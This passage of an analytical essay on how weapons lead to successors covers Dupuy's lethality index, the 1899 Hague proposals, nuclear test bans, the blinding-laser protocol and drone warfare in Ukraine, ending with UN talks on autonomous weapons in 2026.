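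Broader factors mattered about as much. World population and connections between societies both predicted later advances, while a state's own size and administrative sophistication had no detectable effect. For example, Arabia acquired much of Eurasia's military technology around 300 CE, when its states were still small but its trade with the Persian and Roman empires was growing. A model that left out past scores and cultural similarity still explained 72 percent of the variation.

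The study does not separate invention from copying. A kingdom that adopts its neighbour's crossbows gains as many points as the kingdom that invented them, so connections may predict the spread of weapons better than they predict discovery. The score also measures the variety of military technology, including armour and walls, which make war less deadly for the people they protect. Some societies lost technologies for a time. Turchin and colleagues accept that a factor they left out could be driving both their predictors and the scores.

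### Deadlier weapons and emptier battlefields

Trevor Dupuy, a US Army colonel and military historian, tried to measure destructiveness more directly. His index appears in the Historical Evaluation and Research Organization's *Historical Trends Related to Weapon Lethality* (1964), a study for the US Army. For most weapons, he multiplied six numbers:

- strikes or shots per hour
- people hit by each strike
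- the chance that a hit puts someone out of action
- a range factor, equal to 1 plus the square root of the range in thousands of yards
- accuracy
- reliability

A longbow that could fire 100 arrows an hour to 250 yards scored 100 × 1 × 0.3 × 1.5 × 0.8 × 0.95, or about 34. Dupuy assumed that one person stood in every four square feet, so a shell from a French 75 mm gun, which covered 2,700 square feet, counted as hitting 675 people.

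On this index a sword scores 20, a flintlock musket 47, a First World War machine gun 12,730 and the French gun 340,000. A one-megaton nuclear bomb scores 661.5 million, about 14 times the score of a 20-kiloton bomb. Its yield is 50 times as large, but the index counts the area destroyed, which grows more slowly than yield.

Dupuy said openly that he made up several of these inputs, and different choices can reverse the ranking of two weapons. He gave the harquebus a score of 10, less than a third of the longbow's, mainly because it was slow to load and often misfired. The formula of Kott and colleagues, which weights a projectile's speed much more heavily, gives the harquebus more than twice the longbow's score. Versions of Dupuy's own index also differ. The machine gun is about 270 times as lethal as the flintlock in the 1964 study, but only about 80 times as lethal in the figures cited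 by The Volokh Conspiracy, an American legal blog.

The 1964 study also compared theoretical lethality with what happened in battle. The table shows the study's casualty rates and its estimates for a typical force of 100,000 men.

| War | Theoretical lethality (millions) | Area occupied (square miles) | Killed and wounded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Napoleonic Wars | 5.5 | 8 | 15 to 20 percent |
| American Civil War | 14.3 | 10 | 14 percent |
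| First World War | 232.8 | 140 | 20.5 percent |
| Second World War | 1,280.5 | 1,727 | 18 percent |

Theoretical lethality rose 233-fold between the first and last of these wars, while casualty rates hardly changed. Armies had spread out, with the same number of men occupying 215 times the area. Their density fell from about 12,400 per square mile to about 58. Dupuy thought that armies in the Civil War and the First World War had not yet spread out enough for the weapons they faced.

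The same gap appears when individual weapons are compared. The American 105 mm howitzer of the Second World War had about 160 times the theoretical lethality of a Napoleonic 12-pounder cannon. By the study's estimates, the howitzer caused about 20 casualties per day of battle, compared with nearly 24 for the cannon.

These casualty rates are only roughly comparable. The older ones cover whole battles, while the world war rates come from exceptionally bloody days for a few American units and so overstate what was normal. Lawrence uses average daily rates in *Dispersion versus Lethality* and finds that they declined as weapons became deadlier. He attributes the decline to soldiers spreading out, fighting at longer range and making better use of cover, and concludes that these changes outweighed the improvements in weapons.

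So a successor weapon can be far more lethal in theory without killing a larger share of the soldiers who face it. War could still have become deadlier overall, because battles that lasted a day or two in Napoleon's time could last for months in the world wars, and total losses can rise even as the daily rate falls. Dupuy's assumption of tightly packed targets is unrealistic for a modern army, but it is closer to the truth for a crowded city hit by a nuclear bomb, because the people there can't spread out as soldiers can.

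Governments still want a single number for lethality. Britain's 2025 Strategic Defence Review called for a tenfold increase in the army's lethality and also recommended developing a way to measure it. *Measuring Lethality* (Reynolds and Watling, 2026) warns that a single figure hides the things lethality depends on, such as how quickly soldiers can find targets and how much ammunition they have. It proposes four separate measures instead.

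### From lone inventors to research budgets

The Historical Evaluation and Research Organization also looked at where new weapons came from. It listed 18 major advances in lethality, from the long Macedonian pike of about 359 BC to the atomic bomb. It concluded that people usually developed a weapon because they saw an opportunity to make or improve one, and rarely to solve a particular tactical problem. This supports the technology-push view, although the study also found that experience of a major war always seemed to stimulate invention.

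Armies typically adopted a new weapon 15 to 20 years after its invention and needed about another 20 years to learn to use it fully. That learning period had not become shorter over the previous century, even though science was producing new weapons faster.

For most of history, inventors could not reliably build on earlier work. Theodore Ropp, a historian who contributed to the study, pointed out that craftsmen kept their methods secret and that much of their knowledge died with them. For nearly two thousand years, builders of war galleys repeatedly rediscovered the same ways of arranging rowers. Ropp thought continuous development became possible only when modern states brought science, industry and the armed forces together.

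Military budgets show this change. Koubi found that research had risen from under 1 percent of military spending to as much as 13 percent, and the share is now even higher in the United States. For fiscal year 2025, the Defense Department requested about $143 billion for research, development and testing out of about $850 billion, or 17 percent.

This is good evidence that the search for new weapons became permanent, as we would expect if wartime laboratories outlasted their original projects. It is weaker evidence about what the search produced. Much of the money goes to radios, software, testing and the like, and a department can spend more on research because each new aircraft is harder to design. Civilian research also grew enormously after 1945, so the growth in military research may have been part of a wider change.

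### One curve, two explanations

A steady trend can't separate cumulative invention from a common cause, because both can produce exactly the same curve. Suppose each new weapon helps inventors find the next, so that weapons technology, T, grows in proportion to itself at a rate g. Then

T(t) = T₀ × e^(gt)

where T₀ is the starting level. Now suppose instead that weapons have no influence on later weapons, but general science, S, grows at the same rate and T is always a fixed fraction, a, of S. Then

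T(t) = a × S₀ × e^(gt)

If a × S₀ equals T₀, the two curves are identical.

Departures from the trend could be more revealing. If weapons build on each other, an unusually early advance should tend to make later weapons early too. If general science sets the pace, later weapons should gradually return to the trend. Kott and colleagues did not test this, and the uneven spacing of the weapons in their data would make it difficult. Turchin and colleagues came closer by including past scores, but their data can't distinguish a society that builds on its old weapons from one that only keeps them.

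The records also leave out most of the failures. Suppose that inventors produced 100 kinds of weapon and that only ten led to more destructive ones. A historian who traced today's deadliest weapons back through their predecessors would find mainly those ten, and might conclude that weapons nearly always lead to more destructive ones, when the true rate was one in ten. Dupuy's 18 advances are all successes by definition, and the small-arms data contain few, if any, designs that never got beyond a workshop. To estimate how often one weapon leads to another, researchers would also have to count the weapons that states abandoned, banned or never tried to improve.

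## What has stopped states from building the next weapon?

Long-run data on weapons mostly leave out those that governments agreed to do without. Such agreements can show whether states are able to stop deliberately before the next weapon, but only if someone would otherwise have built it.

### The Russian proposals of 1899

In August 1898 Russia invited other governments to a peace conference. The foreign minister, Count Muravyov, complained in the invitation that states were spending millions on weapons that "a single new discovery" could make worthless the next day, according to the translation in Econlib's *The Czar and Disarmament*. In January 1899 he sent out a list of topics. One was a ban on armies and fleets using "any new kind of fire-arms whatever", new explosives, or any gunpowder stronger than the existing kinds. Frederick Holls, a member of the American delegation, printed the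 full text in *The Peace Conference at the Hague* (1900).

The Russian proposal was an unusually direct attempt to stop a qualitative arms race. It would have applied to the use of new weapons but not to research, so inventors could have kept working. Muravyov told the British ambassador that Russia was not committed to every item it had proposed and might oppose some of them. The conference met at The Hague from May to July 1899, and military delegates voted on specific versions of the idea.

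| Proposal | Result |
|---|---|
| No gunpowder stronger than existing kinds | Unanimously rejected |
| No field guns better than the best already in use | Rejected by everyone except Russia and Bulgaria, which abstained |
| No new high explosives | Rejected by 12 votes to 9 |
| No "mining shells" for field guns | Rejected by 11 votes to 10 |
| No automatic rifles | 9 in favour, 6 against, 6 abstentions |

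More states voted for the proposed ban on automatic rifles than against it, but Russia was the only great power in favour, and the delegates left the matter for governments to study. William Crozier, an American army captain, said openly that his country did not think limits on military inventions helped peace. He also argued that banning stronger gunpowder could work against one of Russia's aims, saving money, because a stronger powder might burn at a lower temperature and wear out guns more slowly.

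Russia argued that it was a good time to stop introducing new types of rifle because all the armies had much the same one. But it wanted to allow improvements to existing types, and delegates couldn't agree on how much improvement made a new type. They tried to settle this by limiting details such as the speed and weight of the bullet, but failed.

Historians disagree about Russia's motives. Finabel (2026), a European organisation for cooperation between armies, notes that some connect the initiative with Germany's new quick-firing artillery. Others credit the writer Jan Bloch, who had warned about the growing burden of modern war, as Hayashi (2017) explains in *The Role and Importance of the Hague Conferences*. The proposal on field guns gives some support to the view that Russia acted out of self-interest, because it would have let a country with inferior guns adopt the best existing model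 before it had to stop. Russia's behaviour in 1907 also gives this view some support, because Russia was then rebuilding its forces after a war with Japan, and arms limits were missing from the agenda of the second Hague conference. Huntington expected the navy that was behind to gain most from a new type of ship, but a state that is behind and short of money may prefer a freeze because it cannot afford the next round of weapons.

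States went on to build most of the weapons Russia wanted to prevent. By 1914 the great powers had submarines and better explosives, and automatic rifles followed more slowly. But even a successful freeze would have protected soldiers in the First World War less than it might seem, because machine guns and quick-firing artillery already existed in 1899.

The conference did adopt three narrower bans, including one on gas projectiles, which Germany got round in 1915, and one on dropping explosives from balloons. Delegates first wanted the balloon ban to be permanent, but at Crozier's suggestion they limited it to five years to allow for future inventions. It probably prevented very little, because balloons were too inaccurate to be much use as bombers and the ban ran out before aeroplanes could bomb effectively.

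The third ban covered bullets that expand in the body. It passed in committee by 20 votes to 2, over the objections of Britain and the United States. Britain's delegate complained that a man in India had been hit five times by ordinary British bullets and could still walk to hospital. Most armies could accept the ban because they already had a good alternative. Finabel points out that smokeless powder required bullets with a hard metal jacket, and these generally did not expand.

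### Limits on nuclear tests

A test ban works less directly than a ban on a weapon, because designers can still invent new designs but can't prove that they work. Four agreements between 1958 and 1996 limited tests in different ways.

| Agreement | What it stopped | What continued |
|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, 1958–61 | All American, British and Soviet nuclear tests | Design, production and tiny experiments |
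| Treaty of 1963 | Tests in the air, in space and under water | Underground tests |
| Treaty of 1974 | Underground weapon tests above 150 kilotons | Smaller underground tests |
| Treaty of 1996 | All nuclear explosions by its members | Simulation, and experiments without a chain reaction |

The testing moratorium began in the autumn of 1958, when the three nuclear powers opened talks on a permanent ban. The United States and the Soviet Union had hurried to test before it started, and they set off about 111 explosions that year. The Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961, the United States followed, and the two countries carried out about 175 tests in 1962. From 1958 to 1962 they averaged about 71 tests a year, including the years with none, compared with 48 in 1957. The moratorium therefore changed the dates of tests more than it reduced their number.

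Weapons work continued throughout the testing moratorium. The American stockpile more than tripled between 1957 and 1960, and the first American warhead for a submarine missile entered service in 1960. Los Alamos ran about 35 experiments to check that bombs would not go off by accident, each releasing less nuclear energy than half a kilogram of TNT. France, which had not joined the moratorium, exploded its first bomb in February 1960. The pause probably delayed some designs, but the Soviet Union exploded the Tsar Bomba less than four months after Khrushchev decided to resume testing.

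Negotiators had hoped that the 1963 treaty would cover underground tests too, but they could not agree on inspections. Seismometers could not always distinguish a small explosion from an earthquake. The United States wanted seven inspections a year on Soviet territory, but Khrushchev, who suspected spying, would accept no more than three. Tests in the atmosphere were easier to ban because other countries could detect their radioactive debris without inspections.

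The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty greatly reduced fallout, but it did not stop the search for new kinds of weapon. About three-quarters of all American and Soviet tests took place underground, most of them after 1963. The Joint Chiefs of Staff had supported the treaty on condition that the United States kept up an active underground testing programme and strong laboratories. Those laboratories later tested the neutron bomb, a small hydrogen bomb designed to kill mainly by radiation, and small warheads for MIRVs. In the 1980s they tried to build an X-ray laser powered by a nuclear explosion for Reagan's missile defence.

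If the treaty stopped any weapon, it was most likely the giant bomb McNamara had requested five months earlier, although support for it was already weak because officials could not name a target. The treaty also ended nuclear explosions in space. An American test there in July 1962 had damaged several satellites, and without the treaty both countries might have learned much more about using such explosions as weapons.

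The 1974 treaty limited nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. Both governments said they would observe it from 1976. Arms Control Wonk's *The return of nuclear testing?* recounts that the treaty was still stuck in the US Senate during the Reagan administration because of arguments over Soviet cheating. It did not limit the yield of the weapons themselves, and the American B83 bomb entered service in 1983 with a yield of about 1.2 megatons, eight times the test limit. Its designers could test parts of the design at lower yield and calculate the rest, because they had decades of data from similar bombs.

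### The 1996 test ban

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty was the first of these agreements aimed openly at successor weapons. Its preamble lists "ending the development of advanced new types of nuclear weapons" as one purpose of stopping tests. However, its binding terms prohibit only nuclear explosions, not the design of new weapons. India refused to sign, partly because it thought the established nuclear powers would keep improving their weapons by other means.

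Limits on nuclear testing have held back new weapons to some extent. American laboratories now use supercomputers, lasers that fuse tiny capsules of hydrogen, and experiments that squeeze plutonium without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction. With these tools and records from more than a thousand tests, they can maintain old designs and adapt them, as they did for the B61-13 bomb. No nuclear power is known to have fielded anything as novel as the X-ray laser, but that project had disappointed its supporters before American testing ended. The end of the Cold War also deserves much of the credit for the halt in testing, because the Soviet Union last tested in 1990, Britain in 1991 and the United States in 1992, before the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty made the halt more formal.

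The test ban is probably a bigger obstacle to countries with little experience. A simple atomic bomb can work the first time. The United States used the Hiroshima design without testing it first, and South Africa assembled six bombs without a confirmed test. It is much harder to trust an untested hydrogen bomb, as Fermi and Rabi argued in 1949. North Korea, which never signed the treaty, greatly increased its yields over six tests. The first explosion, in 2006, yielded less than a kiloton. The sixth, in 2017, probably yielded well over 100 kilotons, and the government called it a hydrogen bomb. A country that observed the ban would find it very hard to develop such a weapon and be confident that it worked.

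The 1996 treaty therefore preserves an advantage for countries that had already tested a lot. The United States has carried out more than half of the world's 2,000 or so nuclear explosions, while China is known to have carried out about 45. Experts quoted in *Experts: Full nuclear weapons tests would backfire on US* (Losey, 2025) warned that if the United States resumed full tests, other countries would follow and could catch up in nuclear knowledge. Russia wanted a freeze in 1899 although it was behind. In nuclear testing, the United States has the stronger reason to want a freeze because it leads, yet its Senate voted against the treaty in 1999.

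### Blinding lasers

In October 1995, governments agreed on a protocol banning laser weapons designed to blind people permanently, a rare case of a ban that came before armies had used the weapon widely. A Chinese state company was already advertising a portable laser that could injure eyes at a range of several kilometres, and the US Army was developing one that soldiers could mount on a rifle. The Pentagon cancelled the American project that month. Without the campaign against these lasers, some armies would probably have bought them, at least in small numbers.

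The ban on blinding lasers was easy to accept partly because the weapon offered little military advantage. A laser needs a clear line of sight, smoke can block it, and goggles can protect against known wavelengths. A rifle could already put an enemy out of action. Governments had reasoned similarly in 1868, when they banned small exploding bullets because ordinary bullets were enough to disable a soldier. Many people also found deliberate blinding repellent, and generals had to consider that their own troops might be blinded.

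States also gave up very little. The protocol bans the use and transfer of blinding laser weapons but does not explicitly ban making or keeping them. Armies may still use lasers to measure distances, guide bombs and disable an enemy's optical equipment, even if this sometimes blinds somebody by accident. A blinding laser is not a successor weapon by most measures, since it releases less energy than a rifle and kills fewer people. The protocol is good evidence that states can stop a cruel weapon early, but much weaker evidence that they could stop a more destructive one that their generals wanted.

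### Civilian technology and military secrets

Almost all technology has both civilian and military uses, so this fact alone can't explain why some weapons are harder to limit than others. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, argue that the problem lies in the information that states need in order to trust an agreement. They compare technologies in two respects:

- **How easy it is to tell military from civilian use.** If the two look alike, inspectors have to examine much more to find a violation.
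- **How widely the technology is built into armed forces and the economy.** If it is found everywhere, inspectors who check one thing may learn secrets about many others.

Arms limits are hardest to achieve when a state needs intrusive inspections to catch cheating but its rival has good reason to refuse them. Biology comes close to this, because the equipment that grows microbes for vaccines can also grow them for weapons and is common in industry. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspections. A large missile in a silo is much easier to recognise and count.

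Nuclear explosions had civilian uses too. The Soviet Union used more than a hundred to put out gas fires, create underground storage and do other engineering work, and India described its 1974 test as peaceful. Outside observers could not be sure that such an explosion taught weapons designers nothing. The 1996 treaty avoided the problem by banning nuclear explosions for any purpose. States could accept this because the civilian uses had turned out to be worth little, whereas those of biotechnology are too valuable to give up in the same way.

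Vaynman and Volpe's theory explains some of the other cases less well. An automatic rifle is easy to recognise and had little importance for the civilian economy, but most great powers still refused to ban it in 1899 because they might want it. Military lasers are hard to tell apart from lasers used to measure distance, yet states banned blinding ones without inspections. How much a state wants a weapon seems to matter at least as much as how easily others can check that it has none. The theory is most useful for weapons that states value but would give up if they could be sure that their rivals had done the same. The 1963 dispute over underground tests fits this description well.

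### Restraints in late 2026

President Trump turned down Putin's offer to keep observing New START's main limits after the treaty expired in February 2026, and Secretary of State Marco Rubio called for a new kind of arms control that included China. No negotiations had begun by December, according to *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) by the Arms Control Association, which campaigns for arms limits and blames Trump for wasting several opportunities. Russia is not offering much either. In August the Russian newspaper Kommersant (2026) quoted a source who saw no point in new Russian proposals under current conditions. In September a Kremlin spokesman told reporters that talks should have started "yesterday" and would take a long time (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*, 2026).

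The loss of New START matters more for the size of arsenals than for new kinds of weapon. The treaty limited each side to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads, but it did not stop Russia from developing the Poseidon torpedo or the Burevestnik cruise missile.

The halt in nuclear testing has lasted, though it looks less secure. In October 2025 Trump ordered tests "on an equal basis" with other countries. His meaning was unclear because he gave the order to the Pentagon, while the Energy Department is responsible for testing warheads (Lewis and Stein, *A Return to Nuclear Testing*, 2025). The United States later accused China of conducting a very small nuclear test in June 2020, and it has accused Russia of such tests too. The Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026) describes the seismic data on the alleged Chinese test as inconclusive. The 1996 treaty banning nuclear tests has 188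 signatures, but it is not formally in force because nine countries that must ratify it, including the United States, have not done so. Until they do, nobody can demand a short-notice inspection to settle whether a test took place.

On 30 September 2026 the United States set off a large chemical explosion in a tunnel in Nevada. The NNSA (2026), the agency in charge of American nuclear warheads, wanted to improve its ability to detect small nuclear tests. The experiment imitated "decoupling", in which a country sets off a nuclear bomb inside a large underground space to weaken the shock that seismometers pick up. *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) connects the experiment to the suspicions about China. Better detection would make the test ban easier to trust, but it could also produce evidence that gives Trump a reason to resume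 testing.

At a meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, Trump, Putin and President Xi Jinping of China declared that nuclear war must never be fought and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. But they set no timetable and announced no arms control talks, and Putin said the declaration had no ambitious goals, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). The three countries have discussed nuclear matters with Britain and France since 2010 without agreeing on any reductions.

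The Arms Control Association wants all five to freeze the size of their nuclear forces and add no more warheads to existing long-range missiles and bombers. Such a freeze would be easier to define than Russia's 1899 plan, because counting missiles is simpler than deciding what makes a rifle new. But if it limited only numbers, each country could replace old weapons with new types.

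## Are autonomous weapons following the pattern?

Autonomous weapons, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action. Several states are working towards them, and no treaty deals specifically with such weapons. The war in Ukraine offers the most detailed record so far of how each step towards autonomy leads to the next. Human pilots steer most drones in that war, often wearing goggles that show the drone's camera view. But a growing number are AI-enabled weapons, in which AI helps with guidance, targeting or some other task.

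### Jamming and the cable

The small attack drones used in the war in Ukraine began as racing drones carrying explosives. CNAS, an American think tank, credits Ukraine with pioneering them and notes that Russia soon copied the idea. *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, Molloy's study for the Australian Army, draws on 38 interviews, many with Ukrainian soldiers and manufacturers. Seven Ukrainian companies were making about 5,000 drones a year in 2022. In 2025, more than 500 companies made 4.5 million, a 900-fold increase.

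A jammer can defeat such a drone by drowning out its radio signal. In 2023 Russia had at least one major jamming system for roughly every 10 kilometres of front, and Ukraine was losing about 10,000 drones a month to all causes, according to research summarised in Unmanned Airspace's *Ukrainian drone losses “at 10,000 a month”*. Pilots first responded by changing frequency. In 2023 most drones used bands near 868 and 915 megahertz, but by 2025 drones used frequencies from about 300 to 1,200 megahertz. Jammers then had to cover more frequencies with more power. According to Molloy, a 20-watt jammer could work in 2022 or 2023, but by 2026 one with less than about 50 watts per channel was often not worth using.

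A drone that trails a fibre-optic cable avoids the problem because it needs no radio link. On 7 March 2024 the Ukrainian radio expert Serhiy Beskrestnov reported that Russia was using such drones, and Ukraine had its own version a week later. One manufacturer told Molloy that his company had already built a cable-guided drone in 2022, when 500 metres of cable cost $1,000. At that price, 15 kilometres would have cost $30,000, sixty times as much as a $500 drone. Jamming gave both armies a reason to want the cable, but they could not use it widely until civilian industry, mostly in China, made it cheap. Vivdych (2026) reports in *20% to 70%* that by September 2026 cable-guided drones made up 70 percent of the drones used by Ukraine's National Guard, up from about a fifth.

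### Guidance by AI

Software can also replace the radio link at the end of a flight. The pilot chooses a target, the drone locks on to its image, and the software steers the last stretch even if the signal fails. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, published in March 2025, estimates that autonomous navigation raises the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. The study is based on interviews with officials and manufacturers, some of whom sell these products, so the estimate may be optimistic. Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, about half a percent of the nearly 2 million drones it built that year. In mid-2026 Molloy still described such AI guidance as "immature and unreliable at scale".

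War Room (2025), a US Army War College publication, presents AI targeting as the next answer to jamming after the cable. But jamming is only part of the explanation. Ukraine also has fewer soldiers than Russia and little time to train pilots, so it would have had good reasons to want self-guiding drones even without jamming. CSIS adds two other causes, commercial competition and Chinese limits on exports of drone parts.

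### Drones against drones

Russia attacks Ukrainian cities with long-range drones based on the Iranian Shahed, which cost $35,000 to $45,000 each. Shooting one down with a missile that costs millions is far more expensive for Ukraine than the drone is for Russia. In February 2024 a Ukrainian unit destroyed a fixed-wing drone with a small piloted one for the first time, and Ukraine then developed specialised interceptors costing $1,000 to $5,000. It made 100,000 of them in 2025. Molloy reports that by 2026 they accounted for one in three Russian air targets destroyed over Ukraine. Russia could still get drones through by launching more. In its largest attack, in March 2026, it sent 999 drones, so even a defence that stopped 90 percent would have let about 100 through.

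Russia also made its drones faster. On 28 August 2026 it launched 96 strike drones, about 70 percent of them jet-powered, according to Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Ukraine Drone Brief*. Mobile gun crews once had about a minute to react but could now have as little as six seconds, according to Katola (2026), in *Ukraine’s new interceptor drone moves toward mass production after first kills*. Ukraine's fastest interceptors typically reached only 300 to 400 kilometres an hour. Manufacturers were building their own jet engines and training AI to guide interceptors, according to ABC News' *Drones outpace Ukrainian defenses as manufacturers race to build new interceptors* (2026). By late October some units reported stopping about 80 percent of the jet-powered drones, according to Euronews' *Ukraine improves drone interception rates despite Starlink disruptions* (2026).

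Jamming has since become important again. Some newer Shaheds carry radios that link them in a network, so a pilot can steer them from far away. Ukraine responded by setting up a large jamming system in Kyiv, which Safronov (2026) describes in *Anti-MESH Dome Deployed in Kyiv to Disrupt Shahed Communications*.

The next step might be a swarm, a group of drones that share information and divide targets among themselves. In early 2025, CSIS found only small experiments with swarms. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) reports that neither side had fielded a fully autonomous swarm by August 2026. Hundreds of drones launched together are not a swarm in this sense unless they coordinate with one another, so mass launches alone don't support the claim by Defence Connect, an Australian trade publication, that the war had crossed the "swarm threshold".

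| Step | Date | What it probably answered | Evidence for the link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cable-guided drones | March 2024 | Jamming | Strong, since a cable defeats jamming and Ukraine matched Russia's within a week |
| AI guidance near the target | From 2024 | Jamming and a shortage of trained soldiers | Good, but with several causes |
| Interceptor drones | February 2024 | Cheap enemy drones | Strong, since they have no other purpose |
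| Jet-powered strike drones | Common by August 2026 | Slow interceptors and guns | Inferred from the timing and the speed |
| Faster interceptors | September 2026 | Jet-powered drones | Strong, since the manufacturers give this reason |
| Autonomous swarms | Not yet fielded | Jamming and interceptors | A forecast |

### More destructive or more effective?

Drones are not successor weapons if the measure is yield. If each of the 4.5 million small drones that Ukraine made in 2025 had carried two kilograms of explosive, the total would have been about 9 kilotons, less than the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. The drones' propellers grew from seven inches in 2022 to as much as thirteen by 2024 and 2025, but CSIS's *The Russia-Ukraine Drone War* attributes this to the extra equipment the drones carry. The Economist's *How cheap drones are transforming warfare in Ukraine* (2024) cites research suggesting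 that a drone needs about five kilograms of explosive for a good chance against an armoured vehicle. That is still small by the standards of artillery and bombs.

Accuracy makes a much larger difference. If 15 percent of drones hit their targets, a thousand drones score 150 hits. At 75 percent, they score 750 with the same amount of explosive. Similarly, better guidance allowed nuclear missiles to destroy silos with smaller warheads.

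In June 2025 Ukraine hid small drones in trucks, drove them close to Russian air bases and attacked long-range bombers on the ground. Each drone carried a 1.6-kilogram charge. Ukraine said it used 117 drones, so the whole attack required less than 200 kilograms of explosive. Molloy reports that the attack destroyed or damaged 41 aircraft, worth about $7 billion. American officials thought the number was closer to 20, which would still be a large loss from so little explosive. Pilots steered the drones through Russian mobile phone networks, and AI helped with flying and aiming.

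Drone attacks still require more people than one might expect. One of Molloy's interviewees listed a driver, a technician, a pilot, an explosives specialist and a commander for a single mission, plus separate crews to scout and relay the signal. But autonomous features shorten the training needed, to between 30 minutes and a day by CSIS's estimate.

A simple formula shows why coordinated groups could matter more than better aim. The harm a team can do in a day is roughly

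H = n × p × d

where n is the number of drones it can launch, p is the chance that each one hits, and d is the damage from a hit. AI guidance raises p, but p can never exceed 1, so going from 15 percent to perfect accuracy would multiply the harm by less than seven. There is no such ceiling on n. A team that flies 10 drones a day one after another might launch 500 if the drones could find targets and avoid each other without pilots. The team would still need 500 drones and enough targets, and the enemy would be trying to stop it.

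Defences have reduced the damage considerably. The Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, found that only about 10 percent of Ukraine's long-range strike drones reached their targets, according to Militarnyi's *Around 10% of Strike Drones Reach Targets After Penetrating Russian Air Defenses*. Each drone costs $20,000 to $80,000, so Ukraine spends about $200,000 to $800,000 on drones for each one that arrives. Justin Bronk, an analyst at the same institute, says even fewer do decisive damage, according to UK Defence Journal. Yet Plichta, in *Precise mass in action*, concluded that the attacks harmed Russia severely between 2022 and early 2025. Both findings can be true because an oil refinery is worth far more than the drones lost on the way to it. Molloy reports that strikes in the first five months of 2026 hit at least 15 refineries and put nearly 40 percent of Russia's primary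 refining capacity out of action.

Soldiers have also adapted as Dupuy would have expected, by spreading out. Assault groups in Ukraine now often have just three to ten people. It is hard to tell how many deaths drones have added. Molloy attributes about 80 percent of battlefield casualties to drones in one passage but says in another that artillery still causes the majority.

The effect may be greatest for groups that never had an air force. Kempkey and colleagues cite a rise in drone attacks by Mexican cartels from 5 in 2020 to 233 in 2022. They note that fighters have so far taken human skill rather than AI from war zones, so cheap piloted drones were enough to produce this increase.

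### Ukraine as a testing ground

Kempkey and colleagues argue that wars like the one in Ukraine speed up competition between the great powers. They call these wars "non-great-power conflict", meaning any war in which at least one side has no great power, so Ukraine counts even though they treat Russia as a great power. Their argument has two steps, which they warn "are not equally secure".

In the first step, which is considered close to certain, fighting speeds up the development and spread of AI-enabled weapons. The war in Ukraine has shortened development from years to months, and Russia, China, Iran and North Korea trade parts, workers and lessons. China supplies an estimated 80 percent of the critical electronics in Russian drones. Iran's Shahed designs are tested in Ukraine, and the lessons help improve weapons that later go to armed groups such as the Houthis in Yemen.

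The second step is that this progress feeds an arms race between great powers and makes war between them more likely. They write the probability of such a war as

P = E × C × G

Here C is the usual rate of crises between great powers, G is the chance that a crisis becomes a war, and E is the factor by which smaller wars multiply the risk, so an E of 1 means they have no effect. Suppose a crisis occurs in one year out of ten and 2 percent of crises lead to war. The yearly risk is then 0.2 percent, and an E of 1.5 would raise it to 0.3 percent. Kempkey and colleagues do not estimate E. They think it is probably above 1, but call the increase uncertain and "possibly modest". Drones may favour defenders, for example by inflicting ruinous losses on massed tank attacks, and arms races don't reliably lead to war.

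For successor weapons, the relevant part of this second step is that great powers respond to the war by searching harder for new weapons, whether or not they later fight. Kempkey and colleagues think the race is likely to intensify, but they concede that much current investment may have little to do with any particular war.

### Is it an arms race?

Michael Horowitz argued in a 2018 article that AI is a general-purpose technology, closer to electricity or the combustion engine than to a missile. If so, advances in civilian AI can produce AI-enabled weapons in many countries at once, without any of those weapons leading to the others. Horowitz still considered rivalry relevant. He expected AI to change the balance of power, possibly in favour of states that adopt it early or integrate it on a large scale. A 2026 RAND report suggests that cheap AI-enabled drones could make quantity more valuable.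 States might then race to build more drones as well as new kinds.

Paul Scharre, a former American defence official, argued in a 2021 article that competition in military AI was not an arms race. Scholars usually reserve that term for rivals that drive each other's military spending up abnormally fast. Scharre found that spending on military AI was far too small to qualify, and thought the competition looked more like an ordinary security dilemma, in which each state's efforts to protect itself worry the others. He was still concerned that states would rush unsafe systems into service. His spending figures are now old. The Pentagon requested $13.4 billion for autonomous systems for fiscal year 2026, though this was only a little over 1 percent of its total request. His objection about the technology holds up better, because AI cannot be counted the way Huntington counted battleships.

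### How the great powers justify their programmes

American officials openly cite both the war in Ukraine and their rivals. In a July 2025 memorandum, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that drones had caused most of that year's casualties in Ukraine and that America's adversaries were making millions of them. The memorandum is direct evidence that a war can influence a great power's plans. His January 2026 AI strategy treated military AI as a race that the fastest side would win. But the United States had already announced Replicator, a programme to field thousands of autonomous systems, in August 2023, mainly to offset China's larger numbers of ships, missiles and troops.

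China usually justifies its programme by pointing to changes in how wars are fought. The Communist Party's October 2025 proposals for the next five-year plan included faster development of unmanned, "intelligent" forces and of defences against them. In a white paper on arms control the following month, the government warned against using AI to seek absolute military superiority. Such documents often criticise the United States without naming it.

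Russia mostly cites its experience in Ukraine. In June 2025 President Putin called for the rapid creation of a separate branch of the armed forces for unmanned systems, in effect copying Ukraine, which had set one up in 2024.

Of these statements, the American ones best fit the action-reaction theory, but as with MIRVs, officials' stated reasons may not be their real ones. The battlefield sequence is better evidence of reaction, because manufacturers there have to solve a particular problem within weeks.

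### Talks at the United Nations

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty they had used to ban blinding lasers. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, wanted a binding agreement by 2026. Before a review conference that November, Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) warned that failure to act would leave civilians dangerously exposed. Halfway through the conference, Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* counted 98 states in favour of binding rules.

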